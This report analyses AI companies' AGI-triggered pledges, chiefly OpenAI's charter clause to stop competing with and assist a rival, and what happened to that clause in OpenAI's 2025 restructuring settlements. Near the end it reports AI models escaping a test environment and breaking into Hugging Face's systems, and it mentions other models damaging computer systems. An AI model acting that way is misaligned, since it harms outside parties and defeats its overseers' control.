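# Corporate pledges triggered by AGI: OpenAI's charter clause, its Microsoft contract and the windfall clause

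## What a pledge triggered by AGI is, and how it could bind a company

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that could do most of the work people do. Several AI companies have made promises that take effect only when such a system exists or is close, and researchers have proposed others. In 2018 OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. For years its contract with Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, contained a clause that would have changed Microsoft's rights once AGI arrived. The windfall clause, proposed by researchers at Oxford, would have AI firms promise to donate part of their profits if those profits grew to a large share of world output.

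A pledge triggered by AGI is a milestone-triggered pledge, an obligation that a company takes on now but that applies only once a stated general milestone is reached. Such a pledge has five parts.

- The trigger is the event or measurement that brings the obligation into force.
- The certifier is the person or body entitled to say that the trigger has occurred.
- The obligation is what the company must then do, pay or refrain from doing.
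- The enforcer is whoever can make the company comply or punish it for failing to. It may be a contracting party, a shareholder, a public official or nobody.
- The procedure for changing the pledge settles who can amend or cancel it, and whose consent they need.

Leaving one part of a pledge blank can make it useless. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes an American foreign aid plan that "suffered from implausibility" for this reason. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that countries with especially sound policies would get more aid and the others less. But it had not settled the base amounts it would raise or lower, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or penalised any country.

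### Why a company would bind itself early

Schelling's essay is mostly about why giving up freedom of choice can be an advantage. Corporations, for example, have a legal "right" to be sued. It looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives, but without it lenders and customers would have little reason to rely on a company's word, and the company would struggle to borrow or sign contracts. A pledge about AGI can similarly help an AI company win cooperation it needs long before AGI exists. Researchers may join more readily if they expect the results to benefit others besides the shareholders. A rival may feel less pressure to cut corners, and a government less pressure to intervene.

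OpenAI has offered reasons of this sort. In a 2023 essay on preparing for AGI, it presented its 2018 pledge and its cap on investors' returns as ways of aligning its own incentives with a good outcome. The cap was meant partly to keep the company from chasing unlimited value and risking the deployment of something catastrophically dangerous. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter whose signatories include law professors and former OpenAI employees, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2018 that the company made its principles public so that the public would hold it accountable. This matters because, as Schelling explains, a reputation can back a promise only if outsiders can see both the promise and whether it was kept.

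Signing early also costs little. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Windfall Clause* that the expected cost to any one firm is low because it is so unlikely ever to earn profits large enough to trigger the clause. The formal model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) rests on the same idea. But a firm's willingness to accept a small chance of a huge bill is only weak evidence that it would pay the bill if it came due.

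The pledge also comes due when it is hardest to keep. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem, which *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) set out for government policy. One of its examples, retold for general readers in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Popular information* (2004), is a tax cut for investment. A government promises the cut to get companies to invest. Once they have invested, the promise has served its purpose, and the government can raise more revenue by withdrawing the cut. Investors who expect this have less reason to invest in the first place. The problem can arise without bad faith. The government may want just what its citizens want at both dates, but by the later date the investment has already happened.

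An AI company is in a similar position. By the time AGI is close, the pledge has already attracted staff and reassured regulators, while keeping it may mean giving up the largest commercial opportunity in the company's history. The economists' remedies also apply. A company can adopt a rule that is hard to change, or it can hand the decision to someone with different incentives, as many countries did when they gave monetary policy to independent central banks. For a pledge about AGI, the decision-maker would be an outside certifier. Rigid rules cannot adapt to events that their drafters failed to foresee, and anyone drafting a pledge about AGI in 2018 had to anticipate many developments.

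### When a company would keep its pledge

Suppose the milestone has arrived and nobody disputes it. A company that looks only to its own interests will keep the pledge if

C < p × F + R

where C is the cost of keeping it, p the probability that somebody successfully enforces it, F the penalty if they do, and R the reputational loss from breaking it, with C, F and R all in money.

In an invented case, keeping the pledge would cost a company $30 billion. The company puts the chance of successful enforcement at 20%, the penalty at $50 billion and the reputational loss at $8 billion. Breaking the pledge then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 50 + 8 = $18 billion, which is less than the cost of keeping it, so the company breaks it. If the chance of enforcement were 50%, the expected cost of breaking it would be $33 billion, and the company would keep it. Years earlier, when the company saw only a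 2% chance of ever reaching the milestone, the pledge had an expected cost of 0.02 × 30 = $0.6 billion, so signing looked cheap.

Reputation may matter least to a company when the pledge is about to apply. Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because each side values future dealings that cheating would destroy, and a company on the verge of AGI might reasonably expect to need its partners much less than before. But the inequality leaves out conviction. Directors may keep a promise because they believe in it. If they do not, employees who do may leave, which is one of the more concrete forms R could take.

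### From the milestone to the obligation

A pledge has an effect only if someone reaches the milestone, the certifier then declares that it has been reached, and the company then honours the obligation. The chance of all three is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone reaches the milestone while the pledge is still in force, a 40% chance that the certifier then declares it, and a 60% chance that the company then does what it promised. These numbers are invented, like the last set, but they show that a pledge can have only a 12% chance of having an effect (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12) even when every step has at least a 40% chance.

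A company that certifies its own milestone can avoid its pledge without breaching it, by declining to declare that the trigger has occurred. If the trigger is vague, no outsider can prove the company wrong, and the reputational loss stays small. A certifier who would profit from the obligation is instead tempted to declare the trigger early.

### AGI as a trigger

In its charter, the statement of principles that contains the 2018 pledge, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

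Almost every term in that definition needs a measurement that the charter does not supply. "Most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours worked or wages paid, and the date of AGI's arrival might differ by years depending on which is used. It is also unclear whether a system must outperform the average worker or the best one, whether the cost of running it matters, and whether physical labour counts. Autonomy comes in degrees. A system might surpass every specialist in one field and still fail at routine jobs in another, so no single test would settle the question. In the 2023 essay, OpenAI instead described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work, and called the first AGI just a point along a continuum. If progress is that gradual, any date for the arrival of AGI is partly a matter of choice.

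A specific dangerous capability is easier to test for than AGI. To find out whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, an evaluator can give it a test network and see what it breaks into. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, has thresholds of this kind, and the company has already declared one of them met. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work as its Astra model approached critical capability in cyber operations, and later designated the model as having reached it. The trigger worked, but the framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model at that level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it.

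Schelling advises parties in such cases to tie the bargain to something observable, even if it is not what they ultimately care about. Employers pay salesmen a commission on sales because they cannot see skill and effort directly. The windfall clause does the same by tying the pledge to profits as a share of world output. Accountants can check profits far more easily than anyone can check for AGI, but profits could lag well behind the technology or go to firms other than the one that built it.

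### Four legal forms

Who can enforce a pledge, and who can change it, depends largely on its legal form.

A public statement binds a company least, because the company can revise it alone and outsiders usually have no right to sue over it. In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that nobody created a mechanism to monitor them, and that at least one company scored zero on five of the eight. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that competition weakens such statements further, since one laboratory's weaker standards give the others a commercial reason to follow. Legislation can make them more binding. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, if it fails to comply with the framework it published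 to meet that law.

A contract gives the other party a right to sue, but that party can also release the company from its promise. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000, in order to convince the seller that he is serious. The seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Microsoft and OpenAI needed nobody else's permission to drop their AGI clause, whose end Willison (2026) recorded in April 2026. Contracts can also make a pledge easier to keep. When OpenAI (2019) took on investors, it had them and its employees sign agreements that its obligation to the charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. These agreements weakened any complaint an investor might make if OpenAI kept its pledge, but they gave the public no way to enforce it.

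A corporate charter provision is part of the founding document that a company files with the state, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation. The provision binds the directors, shareholders can sue over it, and changing it requires a formal amendment. The OpenAI Charter, despite its name, is not such a document. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the pledge to assist a rival would have to be in the certificate to legally bind OpenAI's present business, and it is not there.

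A charitable purpose commits a nonprofit's assets to a stated end, and a state attorney general enforces it. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The Markup (2025) reported that a California deputy attorney general cited articles of incorporation under which OpenAI's assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose. But the purpose is broad, and an official who wanted to enforce a particular promise would first have to show that the purpose requires it. The company may also dispute the obligation itself. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) rejected the argument that it had breached what it called a "purported charitable trust".

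A pledge can combine these forms. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General, who supervises charities, works much like a contract. A San Francisco court resolves disputes under it, and neither side can terminate it alone.

### OpenAI's corporate form, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI has been through three structures, and the 2018 pledge dates from the earliest of them.

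- 2015: OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It lived on donations, and it had no shareholders when it published its charter in April 2018.
- 2019: In March it announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the new company.
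- 2025: On 28 October the chair of the board, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the for-profit had become a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group. The directors of a PBC must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. It appoints all of the PBC's directors and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, held 26% of the shares when the change took effect.

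## OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing and assist a rival

In the long-term safety section of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Its stated reason was concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. In such a race, the laboratory in second place can catch up by skipping tests, and the leader may skip tests to stay in front. If the second-place laboratory drops out and helps the leader, both have less reason to skip tests.

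The stop-and-assist clause fits the charter's account of OpenAI's mission. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. Taken literally, this means OpenAI could achieve its mission even if another laboratory built AGI first.

Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now chief executive of its rival Anthropic, was among those who pressed for the clause. According to Tech Brew's account of a New Yorker article, Amodei's notes show him arguing for a "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would donate its resources to a rival that came closer to building AGI safely. It was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. The published clause does not mention a merger, and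 OpenAI could assist a rival without one. But a merger is the fullest form of assistance, and on this account Microsoft could block it little more than a year after OpenAI made its pledge.

### What the clause commits OpenAI to

OpenAI named no one to judge whether a rival meets the conditions, so it decides for itself. In 2023 that decision would naturally have fallen to the nonprofit's board, which could override any for-profit interest, according to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). Whoever decides must judge a competitor from the outside, and a ruling in the competitor's favour could end OpenAI's main business.

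The charter does not define "value-aligned". The obvious standard is the charter's own commitments to use OpenAI's influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power. Anyone applying that standard would need to know who controls the rival and what they would do with AGI, and a mission statement is poor evidence of either. OpenAI might also have to choose between assisting a rival and avoiding a concentration of power, because two leading laboratories working as one would hold more power than either did alone.

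"Safety-conscious" is easier to check, at least in part, because outsiders can read a laboratory's safety policies and test results and see whether it has ever delayed a product. Anthropic, for instance, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and by its own account held it back for safety research, according to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah. But OpenAI set no minimum standard and did not say whether the rival must be more careful than OpenAI or just reasonably careful. The clause also doesn't cover a reckless rival in the lead, so OpenAI remains free to race against one. There is a good argument for that exception, since helping a reckless laboratory could make matters worse, but it means the pledge doesn't apply to the race in which precautions are most likely to be neglected.

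The rival also has to be a "project", which need not be a company. A government programme would qualify, and a single laboratory inside a conglomerate such as Google might too. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to assess the laboratory or its parent company.

Judging whether a rival "comes close to building AGI before we do" requires information that competitors hide from each other, including what the rival's unreleased models can do, how much computing power it has on order and whether its researchers expect their current methods to be enough. It also requires a settled meaning for AGI, which the charter's definition does not supply. The phrase "before we do" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the rival comes close before OpenAI comes close, or that the rival looks likely to build AGI before OpenAI does. The two readings can give different answers, because a laboratory could come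 close first and still be likely to finish second.

The requirements of "stop competing" have changed a great deal since 2018, when OpenAI was a research organisation with little to sell. It now competes with Anthropic for business customers, programmers and investors. On a narrow reading, OpenAI would only have to stop training more advanced models and could go on selling the ones it had. It would keep earning revenue, but it would also keep drawing customers and money away from the project it was supposed to be helping. On a broad reading, it would have to withdraw products that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI did not say how long the restraint would last, or what would happen if the rival stalled.

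The range of possible assistance is just as wide. At a minimum, OpenAI could share its safety research, which the charter promises to the whole field anyway. At most, it could hand over computing power, staff and its trained models. The rival might refuse the help for fear of exposing its own secrets. Antitrust law also limits how closely two competitors can work together.

OpenAI left all these specifics to "case-by-case agreements". This was partly reasonable, because nobody in 2018 could have known which rival OpenAI would assist or what help that rival would need. But OpenAI did not say what it would have to do while the two sides were still negotiating. It could declare that the trigger had occurred, make an offer that no rival would accept, and carry on as before. A rival could also hold out for better terms. Two years is a short time for competitors to agree on the transfer of a company's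 most valuable assets, especially if an investor has a veto.

The clause gives only one numerical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and offers it as an example. OpenAI wrote that a typical condition "might be" this one, so it could later choose a higher probability or a shorter period without contradicting the charter. Such an estimate is also hard to prove wrong, since a laboratory given a 60% chance of building AGI within two years could fail even if the estimate was sound. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI remarked that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

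The same essay describes the promise more loosely, as a clause about assisting other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them in late-stage AGI development". This 2023 version is broader in that the rival no longer has to be value-aligned, safety-conscious or ahead. But OpenAI's own summary is also milder than the original pledge to "stop competing". It adds the purpose of advancing safety, so a company could satisfy it by sharing safety research while still building AGI itself. It also omits the charter's sample trigger. The essay summarised the charter and did not amend it, so the 2018 wording remained the promise.

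### Two laboratories near the finish

Suppose everyone agrees that OpenAI has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years, that a rival has a 60% chance, and that the rival shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. The rival seems to have met the sample trigger, because its chance is better than even. But OpenAI's chance is also better than even, so it is unclear whether the rival is close to AGI "before" OpenAI in any sense that matters.

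It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI at all or building it first. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI has a 55% chance, and the two chances are independent. There is then a 27% chance that only the rival succeeds (0.6 × 0.45) and a 33% chance that both do (0.6 × 0.55). If each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the rival has a 43.5% chance of being first (27 + 16.5), which is less than even. If the laboratories depend on the same chips and similar methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the rival's chance of being first will be lower still.

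Now suppose that the rival has made the same promise. The outcome depends on which reading the two of them adopt.

| A laboratory must yield if | OpenAI (55%) | Rival (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| another has better-than-even odds | yields | yields |
| another has better-than-even odds and is ahead | yields | continues |
| another has better-than-even odds and it does not itself | continues | continues |
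| another is more likely than not to be first within two years | continues | continues |

On the first reading, each laboratory stops work and offers to help the other, which has also stopped. Their odds of building AGI would soon drop below even, and OpenAI did not say whether a laboratory that has stopped under the pledge may then resume work. A joint halt would at least give both laboratories time to take precautions, unless a third used that time to overtake them. The third and fourth readings allow the race to continue at the stage when the clause was meant to stop it.

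Only the second reading produces the result that OpenAI presumably intended, and it depends on the laboratories agreeing about a gap of five percentage points. They probably would not agree, because each knows its own unreleased work better than the other's and has reason to think well of it. If OpenAI puts its own chance at 62% and the rival's at 58%, it keeps competing and believes the pledge allows it to. A rival that makes the opposite error does the same. An outside certifier with access to both laboratories could settle the disagreement, but the charter does not provide for one.

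More competitors make the sample trigger less likely to apply, even though they make a dangerous race more likely. If three laboratories each have an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years, none has better-than-even odds, so nobody has to stop competing. Yet the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

### The commitment to stay at the cutting edge

In the charter's next principle, OpenAI says it must be on "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient to address AGI's effects on society. This goal is in tension with the pledge to stop competing, but the two are compatible in principle. OpenAI would stay near the front until a suitable rival came close to AGI first, and then stop competing and help that rival. Being near the front would also make the pledge more valuable, since a laboratory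 far behind the leader has little to give up and little help to offer.

The better OpenAI does at staying in front, the less often any rival will be clearly ahead of it. Its effort to stay there also speeds up the competition that the clause is meant to calm. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI had been considering launching its own in March 2023, but Altman told staff to get one out as fast as possible, and ChatGPT appeared about two weeks later. This did not breach the pledge, because nobody was close to AGI in 2022, but it is a fair example of OpenAI speeding up on news that a rival with a reputation for caution might be ahead.

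A company worried about rushing the final stage of AGI development has reason to worry about the earlier stages too, because each fast release attracts investment and talent to the field and brings the final stage nearer. The clause does not address this, since it restrains OpenAI only once a rival is close to AGI. OpenAI might reply that a laboratory that held back early on would have had no influence later. This is reasonable, but it means accepting a faster race in exchange for OpenAI's promise to leave it near the end, when it would have the most to lose by leaving.

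### The board's approach to Anthropic in 2023

As far as is known, OpenAI came closest to using the clause in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. The directors approached Amodei about becoming chief executive and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as TechCentral's *OpenAI board 'approached Anthropic CEO about merger'* (2023) reported within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*, citing The Information, says the aim was to make Amodei the head of OpenAI, and that he declined because of his position at Anthropic. The board then tried other executives before choosing Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

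Later testimony adds a little about how serious the idea was. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told lawyers that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger. The Reuters report quotes another deposition, in which a former OpenAI executive said that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly" before moving on. Both accounts could be true, since the first describes Anthropic's reaction and the second describes the board's deliberations.

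A merger under Amodei would have looked much like the "merge and assist" arrangement he had once argued for, but the circumstances were quite different. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and, according to Reuters, spent about three years catching up after launching Claude in 2023. OpenAI's directors had just removed their chief executive and needed a new one. The Reuters report does not mention the charter, and none of the people involved is publicly known to have connected the merger with the pledge. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the board took the clause seriously, though it does show that the nonprofit's directors could at least consider giving a rival control of the company.

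News of the proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees, according to Reuters, and their anger persisted after Altman returned within days. Employees can press a company to keep a promise they believe in, but here many objected to the kind of step that keeping it might involve. If the board declared the trigger met, it would need researchers willing to work for the rival, because much of the help OpenAI could offer would be their work.

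### The argument that OpenAI should already yield

The 2026 blog post *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argued that the condition for stepping aside, a rival coming close to AGI before OpenAI, had already been met. It cited Altman's statements about timelines as evidence that AGI was near, and model rankings as evidence that OpenAI no longer led.

One reply is that chatbot rankings do not measure how close a model is to AGI. In the best-known kind, users compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The votes reward clear and agreeable writing as well as ability, and they are weak evidence of whether a model could work unsupervised for weeks or do most paid jobs. Rankings based on difficult tasks are more informative, but they too cover only the models that companies let outsiders test. A company that holds back a model, as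 OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra as a precaution in autumn 2026, can therefore fall in the rankings while its research advances.

Another reply is that nobody has a clear lead. Reuters reports that the competition turned in Anthropic's favour in late 2025, when a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, led OpenAI to put more resources into its own tool, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the ranking company Arena, told Reuters that when one of the two companies releases something new, people expect the other to respond. In December 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are close, with Google's not far behind. A lead of a few weeks or a few benchmark points is weak evidence of who will build AGI first.

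The argument's two kinds of evidence are also hard to combine. Altman's timelines are mostly evidence about OpenAI, so they imply that a rival is close to AGI only if the rival is about as advanced as OpenAI. But if the two are level, it is hard to say that the rival is close "before" OpenAI. Showing that the rival is well ahead requires evidence about its own research, which a public ranking does not provide.

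The case that AGI is near has grown stronger. OpenAI aims to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, well within two years of December 2026. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an October 2026 interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Altman discussed internal experiments in which OpenAI's models worked on proofs of problems as hard as Navier–Stokes, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Neither fact settles the matter, because OpenAI said when it announced the goal that it might fail completely, and a system that could do AI research or prove great theorems might still be unable to do most economically valuable work. But an automated researcher could speed up the remaining work considerably. *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned that AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, in which case two years might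 be far too long an estimate of the time left.

Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, while others put the full automation of work at around 2040. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2040, and the same chance each year until it arrives, it has only about a 9% chance of arriving in the next two years. To reach the charter's sample threshold, a forecaster would need to expect one particular laboratory to build AGI by the end of 2028. If there is a 60% chance that somebody builds it by then, and three laboratories are equally likely to be first, each has only a 20% chance.

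On this evidence the sample trigger has probably not been met, mainly because Anthropic does not appear to be clearly ahead of OpenAI. Even if it pulled clearly ahead, it would also have to count as value-aligned and safety-conscious. Its founders left OpenAI in late 2020 promising to put safety first, so it is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI could find grounds to disagree. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, mentions recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into or damaged computer systems. Relations between the two companies are also poor. Altman has publicly called Anthropic's advertising deceptive, and Amodei has accused him of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

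Altman's remarks to staff in October 2026 are the best indication of how OpenAI would now approach the question. He described three possible endgames for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) also reported. By 龙's account, the first, which Altman favoured, was an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would enforce safety standards. The second would in effect merge the main laboratories, or pool their output, in an institution like the physics laboratory CERN. In the third, one company would use its lead to deprive all the others of computing power, which Altman called obviously bad.

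The second of these endgames most resembles the 2018 promise, but it would combine all the laboratories rather than require the runner-up to help the leader. Altman said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which course to promote. He acknowledged that the first two would require large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not yield to its competitors for now.

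## How the charter pledge fared in OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2026

When Altman told staff in October 2026 that OpenAI could not yield to its competitors for now, the promise to yield was still on the company's website, as far as is known. OpenAI had nearly abandoned the promise two years earlier in a plan to become a more ordinary company. Two state attorneys general then included the charter in their conditions for letting a revised plan go ahead. In California they obtained a duty to publish the charter, which is much weaker than a duty to carry it out.

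### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 settlement

OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The plan did not mention the charter. Not For Private Gain later compared the plan with the outcome and concluded that the stop-and-assist clause would have lapsed by default. OpenAI had not committed the new company to the nonprofit's mission. The nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder, so the attorneys general, who supervise charities, could not have overseen the business through it. Only the company's shareholders could have sued if it had grossly disregarded the mission.

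Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published the plan. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine it. The Delaware Department of Justice says that she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted OpenAI to change the plan. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company and that the caps on investors' profits would be removed.

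California and Delaware settled with OpenAI in October 2025, California through a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October and Delaware through a Statement of No Objection issued the next day. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) described its gains as the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got", in remarks to the Financial Times that Not For Private Gain quotes.

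### What the two agreements require

Only paragraph 4 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General deals with the OpenAI Charter. Under it, the PBC "will publish" the charter, as found at its web address. The paragraph describes the charter as setting out "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

On a narrow reading, the PBC's only duty is to keep the document on its website, and the rest of the sentence identifies the document. On a broad reading, the PBC must also use the principles, since an attorney general would have little reason to bargain for a web page alone. The Delaware Department of Justice supports the broad reading in its summary of what Jennings secured, which includes "the PBC using the principles" in the charter as part of the commitment on the mission. But under paragraph 25 of the Californian memorandum, understandings outside its text do not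 bind the parties, so a judge in San Francisco might give little weight to what Delaware believed it had won. Even on the broad reading, OpenAI would decide whether a rival had met the clause's conditions.

Most of the Californian terms have a counterpart in Delaware's statement, and several others bear on the pledge.

| California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Requirement | Bearing on the pledge |
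|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | The PBC publishes the charter | The clause stays in public view |
| 7 | 5 | The Foundation must approve six kinds of decision, including a change of mission or a sale of material assets | It could veto a merger with a rival, but edits to the charter are not on the list |
| 8 | 6 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | They could not refuse to yield because shareholders would lose money, if yielding is a safety issue |
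| 11 | 9 | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of models | It could carry out part of the promise to stop competing |
| 13 | 11 | The PBC supplies staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs | The Foundation might use some of them to assist a rival |
| 19 | 17 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of the mission | A merger would require notice, but deleting the clause would not |

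Paragraph 19 covers some amendments to the "PBC Delaware charter", but that means the certificate of incorporation, not the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI could edit the OpenAI Charter without telling either attorney general beforehand. Whether deleting the clause would breach paragraph 4 depends on which text the parties meant. The state would argue that it agreed to the charter as it stood in October 2025. OpenAI could answer that the memorandum gives a web address and no date, so it only has to publish whatever version is current. The state's argument seems better, because OpenAI's reading might let it comply even after deleting the charter's entire text.

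Paragraph 8 supports the pledge more than its wording suggests. OpenAI presented the pledge as a safety measure, and if the decision to yield is a safety issue, the PBC's directors are not allowed to consider the profits that shareholders would lose. The rule is also in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so directors who honoured the pledge would have a strong defence if an investor sued. But the rule does not oblige them to yield, and they could sincerely conclude that humanity is better off if OpenAI keeps competing. OpenAI has also never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026.

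Outsiders cannot easily tell whether directors obey such a rule. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company applied a patch and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with paragraph 8, partly because of this incident. The sequence suggests haste, but it does not show what the directors knew or considered.

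There is stronger evidence for the power to halt releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. If a rival came close to AGI first, the committee could hold back OpenAI's new models, although the company could presumably keep selling its existing ones.

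The Foundation would find it harder to assist a competitor. If it and the PBC disagree about the resources it needs, the Foundation's board decides, which is formally a considerable power. But paragraph 13 requires any access to research and intellectual property to preserve their value, and giving trade secrets to a competitor would probably destroy much of that value.

The memorandum also has only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, even though paragraph 4 concerns what the PBC will do. If the PBC took the charter down, California's claim under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, for failing to make its subsidiary comply. Paragraph 24 sends such disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum does not set a penalty.

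### Why the certificate of incorporation matters

Not For Private Gain welcomed the charter's survival because it took the settlement as a renewed commitment to the stop-and-assist clause. It also thought the charter would help preserve the original meaning of OpenAI's mission, which might in some circumstances require OpenAI not to compete. Its *An Open Letter* quotes a similar statement by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

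The group was concerned that the certificate of incorporation omits the clause. The certificate does include the mission, so the clause could still matter indirectly. Someone accusing the directors of neglecting the mission could cite the charter as evidence of what OpenAI had understood the mission to require. This argument is weaker than one based on a specific duty, because the directors could cite other parts of the charter, such as its requirement that OpenAI stay at the cutting edge.

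Other companies' promises to humanity also vary in legal weight. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) opens with a promise from each of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's is from the "About" page of its website and OpenAI's is from the charter, but Anthropic's is from its certificate of incorporation. Even Anthropic's is a general statement of purpose, and a court could not tell from it alone when the company must give way to a rival.

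To move the clause into its certificate, OpenAI would have to define terms that the charter leaves open, such as "value-aligned" and "comes close", or leave a court to define them later. Investors would want to know how likely the clause was to make the company abandon its main business. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, which makes such an amendment even less likely.

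### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, six months after the settlement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not mention the charter or its stop-and-assist clause.

The passage closest to the old pledge appears under resilience. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in one respect, since the other efforts need not be ahead of OpenAI or share its values. It also implies that OpenAI might pause, but OpenAI would then resume its own work, whereas the 2018 pledge was to stop competing. The new text also doesn't specify a trigger, even as an example.

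Euronews (2026) covered the principles the next day under a subheading that began "OpenAI will no longer step aside". OpenAI had not deleted the clause, though readers could easily conclude from the subheading that it had. OpenAI's charter page still carried the full wording on 24 June 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it there again in September, the most recent public check. As of December, OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn the clause. Altman did not present the new principles as a replacement for the charter. If he had, California could have asked how that fitted with paragraph 4.

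It is less clear which document OpenAI now uses. In a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and linked to Altman's list. Under paragraph 4, the PBC's guiding principles are supposed to be the charter's. The charter treats competition late in the development of AGI as a danger, but in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that from a commercial perspective competition "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. The same statement proposes shared safety standards for AI companies, so OpenAI still sees a need for some restraint. However, companies can follow common rules while competing, whereas the 2018 clause asks OpenAI to stop competing.

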